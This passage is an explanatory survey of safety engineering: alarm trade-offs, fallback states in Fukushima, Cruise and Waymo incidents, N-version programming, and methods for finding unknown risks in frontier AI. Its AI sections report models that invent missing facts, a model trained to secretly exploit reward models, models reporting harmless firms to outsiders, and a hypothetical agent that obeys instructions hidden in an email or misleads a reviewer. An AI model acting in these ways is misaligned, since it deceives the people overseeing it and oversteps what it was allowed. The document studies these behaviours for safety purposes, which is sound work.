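A language model can abstain by saying it does not know or by asking for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models with over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a medicine's dosage in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. Models abstained almost every time they should have on one dataset of questions with no known answer, but almost never did on a medical dataset.

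Larger models were hardly any better. In the two models tested with and without extra training in step-by-step reasoning, the training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning-trained models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found internal signs that reasoning models could tell whether a problem was solvable, although they failed to abstain. The larger study included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, so its figures may not apply to current models.

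Newer work suggests that the training reward is part of the problem. If only correct answers are rewarded, guessing always earns at least as much on average as abstaining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value c in between for a fallback such as "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p on average, so answering is better than the fallback only if p is greater than c. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for an error and 1 − c for abstaining.

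Adding the middle reward alone was unreliable. In a maze task, ordinary training with c at 0.3 or more soon produced a program that always took the safe exit instead of trying to reach the goal. Arora and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to maintain the incentive to succeed. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their most cautious small model gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training, while the share of problems it solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower.

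The improvement is large, but the model was still overconfident. Its success rate was at most 17.8%, so at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were correct. With c at 0.8, Chow's rule would allow only answers that were more than 80% likely to be correct. The problems were also hard examples of a familiar type, with answers that a program could check during training, so the improvement does not show that a model will abstain on a kind of problem nobody thought to include.

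### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector much better than those in the ImageNet test would cause trouble if surprises were rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 is novel, and a monitor detects 95% of novel scenes but also raises an alarm for 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 scenes:

| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

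Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9%. If the shuttle assesses one scene every ten seconds, its remote staff will get about 147 alarms in an eight-hour day, and fewer than three will be correct. Even some of those will be for harmless scenes, like the horse and cart that the shuttle follows safely.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warns that false alarms lead to alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. If the shuttle's staff did the same, they would act on about 2% of alarms and miss nearly all the real ones. Many alarms at once can also hide the important one. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the trivial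 ones.

Designers also react to false alarms. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before reacting.

To make half the alarms genuine, the shuttle's engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% while still detecting just as many novel scenes. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more novel scenes. Requiring two monitors to agree would raise the share of genuine alarms to about 27% and lower detection to 90%, but only if the monitors made mistakes independently. Two camera-based monitors probably wouldn't, because a strange shadow that confuses one is likely to confuse the other.

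The other option is to use a response that causes less harm. Only about one in 54 alarms is genuine, so responding to all of them is worthwhile if responding to a genuine one prevents, on average, more than 54 times the harm that one response causes. Automatically slowing down for two seconds may meet that condition where calling a person might not.

### Triggers based on consequences

Some triggers respond to signs of possible harm, whether or not conditions are unusual. A residual-current device in a house's electrical supply compares the current flowing out with the current coming back, and cuts the power if the difference exceeds a small limit, often 30 milliamperes. The missing current may be flowing through a damaged kettle or through a person, but the device does not have to distinguish between them. Similarly, a vapour detector at the fuel depot could shut the inlet valve whether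 the petrol had escaped because of a stuck gauge, a cracked pipe or an unexpected delivery.

For a vehicle, the main quantity is speed. Halving it cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, whatever the vehicle hits. The shuttle could limit its speed to what lets it stop within the distance that its sensors confirm is clear. If it takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a, its speed v must satisfy:

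vt + v²/(2a) ≤ clear distance

If the shuttle has 12 m clear ahead, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its speed limit is 6 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. It would travel 3 m before braking and 9 m while braking. At that speed, it could stop for the man with the painting without recognising him as a person, as long as its sensors detect something solid.

With software, the equivalent is to restrict actions that nobody can undo. A program that manages a company's database could read records freely but need a person's approval to delete them, however confident it is. This reduces the number of alarms, because only irreversible actions trigger them and most actions are reversible. But staff who approve hundreds of harmless deletions a day may stop reading the requests, and many small changes can add up to damage that is hard to reverse.

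Consequence-based triggers still require somebody to identify the harm and find a way to measure it. A speed limit does nothing about toxic fumes from the shuttle's battery, and a vapour detector in the wrong place will miss them. These triggers also rely on the response being safe. For example, a shuttle that stops for every solid object could stop on a railway crossing.

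## Fallback states and the ways they fail

Stopping is a sensible response to an alarm on most of the driverless shuttle's route, but on a railway crossing it could kill everyone on board. Engineers have to choose how a system will respond to an alarm without knowing what the trouble will be.

### What a fallback needs

The two-button control on the sheet-metal press protects against causes of injury that nobody foresaw because it meets three conditions. A safe state exists, since a stationary ram doesn't crush anyone. The press can reach that state in time, and reaching it doesn't depend on the light curtain.

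Machine safety standards assume that a hand moves at 1.6 m per second. If a press's ram takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the buttons must be at least 48 cm from the bed, plus any extra allowance. If the brakes wear until stopping takes 0.6 seconds, the operator can reach the bed while the ram is still moving.

The buttons and the light curtain probably both stop the ram through the same hydraulic valve, so neither would work if the valve stuck. The factory would need another way to stop the ram, such as a second valve that cuts off the pressure.

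### Stopping and carrying on

A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state when something fails. On a train with air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure drops and the brakes go on. The designers did not have to list every way of losing pressure.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its essential systems have to be *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep working after a failure, at least until it lands. Many automatic landing systems have extra channels so that the landing can continue if one fails. Regulators also require twin-engine airliners crossing oceans to stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport, often three hours on one engine. If an engine fails, the safe state is a landing at that airport, and the other engine has to keep running until then.

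*Damage-tolerant* structures also give people time to find damage before it causes a failure. Engineers assume that an aircraft's structure contains cracks, and make sure that inspectors can find them before they become dangerous. Suppose inspectors can detect a crack at 5 mm, and it takes another 12,000 flights to break the part. With an inspection every 4,000 flights, they have at least two chances to find it. If each inspection misses 10% of such cracks, two independent inspections miss 1%. The method works whether the crack started at a scratch or at a flaw in the metal, provided it grows no faster than the engineers assumed.

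Damage can still take a form the design does not handle. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 m of its cabin roof in flight. The fuselage had reinforcing strips to stop a single crack from spreading, but many small cracks at neighbouring rivet holes had joined up. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed with the other 94 people on board.

### Fallbacks that need little help

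*Passive safety* relies on effects such as gravity and natural circulation, which need no pumps or outside power. In April 1986, engineers at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho, disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main cooling pumps at full power. As the reactor heated up, its materials expanded, which slowed the chain reaction. Natural circulation of the liquid sodium coolant carried away the remaining heat, and the reactor was undamaged. A passive system can still fail, for example if a closed valve blocks the flow.

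Spacecraft have a *safe mode*, in which they switch off non-essential equipment, keep themselves powered and in contact with Earth, and wait for instructions. On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons flew past Pluto, its main computer overloaded and the spacecraft entered safe mode. Engineers needed about three days to resume normal work. The same pause during the flyby would have left the spacecraft undamaged but ruined the mission, because it could not make a second pass. The team had therefore programmed the spacecraft to recover from faults during the days around the flyby and continue with its schedule rather than wait for instructions.

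In the *simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified one takes over if the complex one is about to lead the system into danger. A switching program times the takeover by checking whether the simple controller could still recover, without having to diagnose what is wrong with the complex one.

For the shuttle, the simple controller could brake. At 6 m/s, with half a second to react and braking of 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 12 m to stop. Suppose the switching program checks every tenth of a second, and the complex controller can accelerate by at most 1 m/s². By the next check, the shuttle could be 0.6 m further on and travelling at 6.1 m/s. At that speed it would need 12.4 m to stop. The program must therefore hand control to the simple controller while at least 13 m ahead is still clear.

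The guarantee covers only what the engineers modelled. If wet leaves halve the braking, the shuttle needs 21 m to stop, so a handover at 13 m comes too late. The simple controller also fails if it relies on the same sensor as the complex one and that sensor misses the obstacle.

Driverless cars fall back to a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop at the roadside or in the lane. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates how safe this condition is. The industry document that defines the term describes a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

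### When the layers share a cause

No single fallback is reliable enough for a nuclear plant or an airliner, so engineers use *defence in depth*, several layers of protection that must all fail before an accident happens. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million. But if they share a basement, and a flood there disables all three on 1 in 10,000 demands, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. A fourth layer in the same basement would hardly help.

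In software, the shared cause can be a mistake that several people make. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system compares the results. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps. If their results differed by too much, they disconnected the system, and backup procedures let the crew land without it. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. Both systems had a good safe state, but neither would enter it if its two programs gave the same wrong result.

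*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a simple anti-missile program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

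Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

In the published counts, a randomly chosen program failed on an average of about 700 cases in a million. If failures were independent, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about one case in a million. The actual average was about 37. Voting among three programs would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, but left more than 30 times as many as independence would imply.

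About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible orders of the points when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Studying at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes, and neither did experience. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

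The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of the method disputed it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson concluded only that nobody should calculate the reliability of several versions as if they failed independently, not that using several versions is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence for the most critical systems.

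The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions inexpensive to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes. If one model writes every version, though, the mistakes could overlap even more than the students' did. A layer that works on a different principle usually protects better. At the fuel depot, a vapour detector adds more protection than a second gauge of the same make would, because it can catch an overflow that both gauges miss.

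### The valves at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had two *isolation condensers*, a largely passive form of emergency cooling. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a tank of water, condenses there, and flows back by gravity. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours of cooling, according to the American Nuclear Society.

The pipes passed through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a broken pipe could release radioactive steam. Each condenser therefore had four valves, two inside the containment and two outside, and a circuit to detect a break. A break would interrupt the circuit's current, which would close any open valves. If the circuit's own power supply failed, the valves would also close, in case there was a leak.

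*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the Japanese government's inquiry, reconstructs what happened on 11 March 2011. The earthquake struck at 14:46, the Unit 1 reactor shut down, and both of its condensers started automatically six minutes later. Operators stopped them after 11 minutes because the reactor was cooling faster than the rules allowed. They then turned one condenser on and off by opening and closing a single valve. At about 15:37 the tsunami cut all power to Unit 1, including the battery supply to the circuit that detects broken pipes. The valves began to close, even though no pipe had broken as far as the inquiry could tell.

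The operators had probably just closed the one valve they were using, so the condenser was off. They would normally have reopened it within minutes, but now other valves in the same loop were closing too. The valves needed power to close as well as to open, and took 20 to 30 seconds. The inner valves apparently lost power partway and stuck at an unknown position. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, later thought it likely that the inner valves of one of the two condensers had lost power even before the signal to close. Nobody could move the inner valves from the control room without mains power, and their handwheels were inside the containment.

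Seven months later, the tank of the condenser the operators had used was still about 65% full, compared with a normal level of 80%. If the condenser had cooled the reactor effectively after the tsunami, far more water would have boiled away. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also concluded that the condenser had not worked after the power failed.

People took hours to work this out. Nobody on the shift had ever operated the condensers, and at first nobody realised that a power failure would close the valves. Some indicator lamps came back at about 18:18 and showed two outer valves shut. The operators opened them, saw only a little steam outside, and feared that the tank was running dry. They closed one valve seven minutes later and did not reopen it until about 21:30. Meanwhile, the emergency centres at the plant and in Tokyo believed that the condenser was working and worried more about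 Unit 2. Yet engineers had calculated at 17:15, from the falling water level, that the top of the fuel would be exposed within an hour.

Whether closing the valves was safe depended on what else had happened:

| Situation | Valves close | Valves stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks, other cooling works | Leak stops | Radioactive steam escapes |
| All power fails, pipe is intact | Emergency cooling stops | Cooling continues for several hours |

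The book chapter *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in the second situation. The designers had chosen a safe state for a leak, but a different hazard produced the same electrical signal.

Making the valves stay open whenever power fails would not clearly be an improvement, because an earthquake could break a pipe and cut the power at the same time. It might be better to close them only when a break is actually detected, and to let operators move every valve by hand. Even working condensers might only have delayed the damage, because someone would have had to refill the tanks.

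The flood was also a shared cause of failure for the diesel generators, the switchboards and the battery supply, which were supposed to back each other up. At Unit 3, the main battery panel stayed dry, so the operators could still read the instruments and start an emergency pump. The core there melted about two days later than at Unit 1.

### The Cruise vehicle that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driver hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise commissioned reports on the crash from a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, and Koopman combined their evidence into a timeline:

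| Seconds after the car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car, which has just begun to brake, hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The software classifies this as a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, to clear the lane. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and find it already moving. |
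| 5.8 | A check on the car's motion detects wheel slip and begins a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). |

The pull-over was the planned fallback, and it could have continued for up to 100 feet. A behaviour check stopped the car because the wheel was spinning while the car hardly moved, but this check did not identify the woman either.

Koopman reports that Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did what its design called for after one. To pull over safely, it needed an accurate picture of its surroundings, but the collision had just made that picture unreliable. Parts of the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area where the pedestrian was. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

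Wrongly moving was a much worse mistake than wrongly staying put would have been. If the collision had been a glancing blow, staying put would have blocked a lane for a few minutes. With a person underneath the car, moving made severe injuries much worse. A car that waits can also move later, but dragging someone cannot be undone. When a system cannot tell which of several situations it is in, the better fallback is the one whose worst result is tolerable in all of them. After a collision, that usually means staying still until somebody has established that it is safe to move. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for remote staff and not moving until the position of every nearby pedestrian is clear.

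Koopman suggests, without direct evidence from the designers, that Cruise may have preferred pulling over because its cars had been criticized for blocking traffic. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. The recall notice, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary.

Some Cruise employees thought it an "insane hypothetical" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They may be right about tracking, but this is a poor defence of the fallback, which exists for situations that designers think too unlikely to plan for. The public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

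### The Waymo vehicles that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other cars had to swerve around them, according to AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

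According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), some of its cars waited in already congested streets during a power cut because remote staff fell behind on a spike in requests from the cars. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes ask the staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

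This can happen abruptly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten staff need 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 1,200 an hour. If each of 1,000 cars sends one request every two hours, 500 arrive per hour and hardly anyone waits. If a power cut raises this to two requests per hour from each moving car, the staff cannot keep up. The queue grows until only 600 cars are still moving, since they send the 1,200 requests an hour that the staff can handle. The other 400 stand still, each for about 20 minutes.

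A single robotaxi stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but its designers could reasonably call the stop safe because other traffic can get round it. If each of 1,000 cars stood still for one minute in every 1,000, for unrelated reasons, only about one would be blocking a street at any time. A power cut can stop hundreds of them at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to sort out if the company handles each car separately. Axios warned that in an earthquake or a fire, hundreds of stationary cars could keep emergency crews from reaching people.

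The fallback also depended on the mobile network and on staff with time to answer a car's request for confirmation, and the power cut affected both. Axios reported that the outage disrupted mobile networks, though Waymo blamed only the backlog of requests.

Designers therefore have to ask whether a safe state would still be safe if every copy of the system entered it at once. If not, they can limit how many enter it or prepare a different response for the whole fleet. Waymo eventually used a fleet-wide response, suspending the service, telling its cars to pull over and park, and bringing them back to the depots in batches. Tow trucks kept removing cars for hours. The company could have prepared for this by simulating a city-wide power cut with the number of remote staff it actually had on duty.

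### The cost of falling back often

Unnecessary fallbacks make a system less useful, and the loss depends on how often they happen and how drastic they are. The shuttle's novelty monitor, with its 5% false alarm rate, raised about 147 alarms in an eight-hour day. If each alarm stopped the shuttle for three minutes, it would stand still for more than seven of those eight hours, whereas slowing it for two seconds each time would add up to about five minutes.

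Fallbacks also carry their own risks. If a sudden stop has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious rear-end collision, 147 stops a day would cause one about every 680 days. A fallback that is very safe each time can therefore become one of the system's main hazards if it is used often.

The usual remedy is to fall back in stages. The shuttle could slow down at the first sign of trouble, pull in at the next safe place if the problem persists, and make an emergency stop only if it might hit something. This disrupts service less than stopping every time, but each extra stage needs its own trigger, and a gentle response may be too slow for a hazard nobody foresaw.

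A company may also weaken a fallback that is triggered often. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce blocked streets, but it also removes some human checks. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake, which Waymo's account does not give. The checks added little if staff overruled the car once in 100,000 requests, but if the rate was once in 100, the company should have hired more staff instead.

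Operators get little experience with a fallback that is rarely used. The operators at Fukushima Daiichi had never seen an isolation condenser run, so they could not easily tell whether it was working. Some had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser roars and blows steam sideways from two vents in the reactor building's wall, but nobody went to look at the vents. A short run of the condenser during training would have taught them what to look and listen for.

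## Finding and ranking gaps in knowledge about advanced AI

Unlike a press or a driverless shuttle, *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no single task. People use the same model to write software, ask about an illness or manage a company's records, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after training it. Developers therefore have good reason to search for hazards that nobody has listed, but their published safety policies contain almost no commitments to do so.

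### What companies have promised

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published policies, called frameworks, for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On the criterion for identifying unknown risks, nine companies scored 0% and the other three scored no more than 10%.

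A framework scores well on this criterion if it commits the company to a process for finding new kinds of risk. The main example is open-ended red teaming. *Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. In the open-ended form, testers look for anything worrying instead of checking for particular dangers. A framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject and 10% if it barely does. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might turn up new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". Most frameworks concentrate on two to four known categories, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI.

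The scores measure what companies write in their frameworks, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the study counted only frameworks, because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Companies can also break their promises, as when xAI, which had committed to sharing test results, released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The assessors were not fully independent. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work that supplied the criteria.

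Companies may therefore search for unknown risks without promising to. But even a sketchy description of such a process would have earned 25%, and OpenAI had publicly promised one in 2023. In the first version of its framework, released as a trial, OpenAI included a "dedicated workstream" for finding and adding new categories of risk, and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored has criteria for deciding which risks to track, including that a risk must be measurable. Nobody can measure a risk they have not thought of, so a company that relies on these criteria needs a separate process for finding new risks.

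Newer versions are not clearly better. Google DeepMind's second framework listed what it would monitor after release, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing, but the third mentions only "post-market monitoring". xAI weakened a commitment to let outside red teams test its safeguards. Meta was the only company that committed to looking for new risks after release and adding them to its risk models. In February 2026, too late for the study, Anthropic published a new version of its policy that removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It explained this change at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done for theirs.

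Some laws now refer to these documents. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make vague ones. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets duties that do not depend on what each company promises. Companies that sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act must consider a broad range of possible risks in addition to the four it names, and must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the Code also requires monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, independent outside assessors. How much these measures uncover depends on the methods used, most of which are new.

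### Hazard analysis of an AI agent

Older methods such as HAZOP and FMEA were designed for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that they are hard to apply to frontier AI. An analyst can list the ways a valve fails, but this is harder for a language model, which has no separate part for each thing it does. STPA suits frontier AI better because analysts look for unsafe control actions and do not need to know how the model works inside.

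Suppose a company uses an *AI agent*, a language model that can take actions with software, to tidy its customer database. The agent proposes deletions, and a member of staff approves or rejects each one. The company wants to avoid losing records that it needs. Approval would be unsafe in at least three situations:

- The reviewer approves the deletion of records that are still in use.
- The reviewer approves a deletion before the nightly backup has finished.
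- The reviewer approves a deletion that goes on to remove more records than the request described.

The analysts then ask how each situation could arise. A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of a deletion could wrongly approve it if the summary is inaccurate. The summary might be inaccurate because the agent misread the data, followed instructions hidden in a customer's email, or deliberately misled the reviewer. The company can reduce the danger from all three causes by showing the reviewer some of the records themselves, without working out which cause is most likely.

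The 2025 proposal to use STPA for frontier AI applied the method to a similar case, an AI agent working inside the company that developed it. The analysis identified causes that a less structured one might miss. But this was a demonstration on one example, and it doesn't show how many hazards STPA itself missed.

The control diagram is the weak point, because an agent that can write and run programs may create connections that the diagram doesn't show. For instance, it could schedule a program that deletes records a week later without asking anyone. The analysts would have to treat every tool the agent can reach as a possible new control path, and redraw the diagram whenever the agent is given another tool.

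One adaptation for AI, which Ziosi and colleagues attribute to Wisakanto and colleagues, starts from a list of the system's characteristics, including its abilities, its knowledge and its *affordances*, meaning what its tools and access allow it to do. Analysts trace paths forward from these characteristics to possible harms, and backward from harms to their causes. Company frameworks tend to concentrate on abilities and treat affordances less systematically. This would be a serious omission for the database agent, because a weak model with permission to delete everything may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that can only read.

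Published catalogues of AI risks can also help reduce blind spots. But like the checklists that engineers use in other fields, they can seem more complete than they are.

### Red teaming without a list

For a 2022 paper, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid members of the public to try to make language models behave badly in conversation. The participants chose their own subjects and produced 38,961 attacks. The researchers grouped these by content and found that they ranged from offensive language to subtler requests for help with unethical but non-violent acts.

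An exercise like this finds problems that company staff might not think of, as paying the public to find a web filter's mistakes did. It also has the same bias towards what participants know and find easy to try, so a crowd will think of many kinds of insult but few ways to misuse a laboratory. The results can be hard to judge, since reviewers in Ganguli's study often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

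A larger difficulty is that nobody knows how many problems the testers missed. One way to find out is to give them a model in which someone else has planted a flaw.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim. Developers often train language models with the help of a *reward model*, a second program that scores their answers. The hidden aim was to do whatever the model expected reward models to score highly, even if users would not want it. For example, it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong.

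Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its internal workings and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. One team is too few to show how much access matters, and the training data contained documents about the favoured features, which gave the other teams clues. But the result agrees with research cited by Ziosi and colleagues, which suggests that testers who see only a model's outputs detect too few of its risks.

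Human audits are slow, so Anthropic built AI agents to carry them out. In results from July 2025, an agent working alone identified the same hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and a version that combined the findings of many separate investigations did so in 42%. Newer models may do better.

Planted flaws also offer a way to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an auditor finds 7 of 10 planted flaws and, along the way, 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditor has found 70% of them:

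N = 14 / 0.7 = 20

About six real flaws would then remain. This method is a form of capture-recapture and has the same weakness. People can plant only flaws they have thought of, and an auditor designed by people with similar ideas will probably find those more easily than flaws nobody has imagined. The estimate of six is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Automated audits can reveal behaviour that few people would have thought to test for. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and software that the tested model deals with, and another scores the resulting conversations. In a trial on 14 models, some tried to report a company's supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when it was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. But the scoring model worked from a fixed list of concerns, so it could overlook behaviour not on the list.

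If an AI auditor and the model it tests had similar training, they may also share blind spots, as the students who wrote separate versions of the anti-missile program did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight. Planted flaws are useful here too, because they show whether an auditor misses something a person can plainly see.

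### Patterns in real use

Once a model is public, its developer can study how people use it. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a tool for this called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation, Clio groups similar summaries, and the model titles each group. Staff can then look through the titles without reading private conversations or deciding beforehand what to look for.

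Clio found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked ordinary by itself, so the problem was visible only in the pattern across conversations, and a filter that checked them one at a time would not have flagged it.

To protect privacy, the tool discards groups that contain too few users. This is sensible, but it can hide new kinds of harm, which usually start with a few people. It also removes the types seen only once, which a Good-Turing estimate depends on, so the estimate would be zero however much remained to be found.

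Conversations also show only part of what happens. If a user follows bad medical advice and falls ill, the illness will probably not appear in the chat. Ziosi and colleagues describe three kinds of information that developers would need to combine: where organisations have built models into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Researchers often have to use surveys and voluntary reports to work out which products contain models. Companies collect usage data inconsistently, and privacy limits what they can share. Public databases of AI incidents record some of the harm, but they rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones.

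### Forecasts from small samples

A developer might test a model on 10,000 requests before releasing it to people who will send many millions. A harmful response that never appears in the tests could occur regularly after release. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast such responses.

For every request there is some probability p that the model gives the harmful response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest ones. A larger set of requests will usually contain a worse worst case. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability tends to rise in a regular way with the number of requests, n:

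−log p_max(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

The developer estimates C and k from the test results. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the harmful response, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The exponent has halved, from 12 to 6, while the number of requests has grown a hundredfold. If that continues, the forecast is:

| Requests | Highest probability of the harmful response |
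|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | About 1 in 130 |

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without waiting for the answer to appear. This works even when the answer is very unlikely. The method therefore uses near misses, much as the nuclear industry's precursor programme does. The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed, so it does not show which requests came close.

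Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, which is why the table stops at 10 million. The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the test requests, so they would fail if customers found a new use for the model or attackers searched for its weak points. Someone also has to specify the harmful response first. Developers can use the method to estimate how often a model will give instructions for a particular poison, for example, but not to find behaviour that nobody has thought to ask about.

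### Writing scenarios and pricing them

Red teaming and hazard analysis both depend on what people can imagine. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a process for organising that imagination. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. In their process, one team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate group of underwriters, specialists who estimate risks for insurers, then judges how often each scenario would occur and how much it would cost. The organisers publish the results and repeat the process.

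The model for this is an American programme that backs up terrorism insurance. In one exercise, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. No such attack has happened, but the scenario specifies the place, time and wind, so insurers can work out which of their customers it would affect. They could not do this if asked only about the risk of terrorism in Atlanta.

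The arithmetic is simple in its basic form. If a scenario would happen λ times a year and cost ξ on average, its expected yearly cost is λξ. An analyst who does no organised speculation might still have thought of it, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate falls short by:

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

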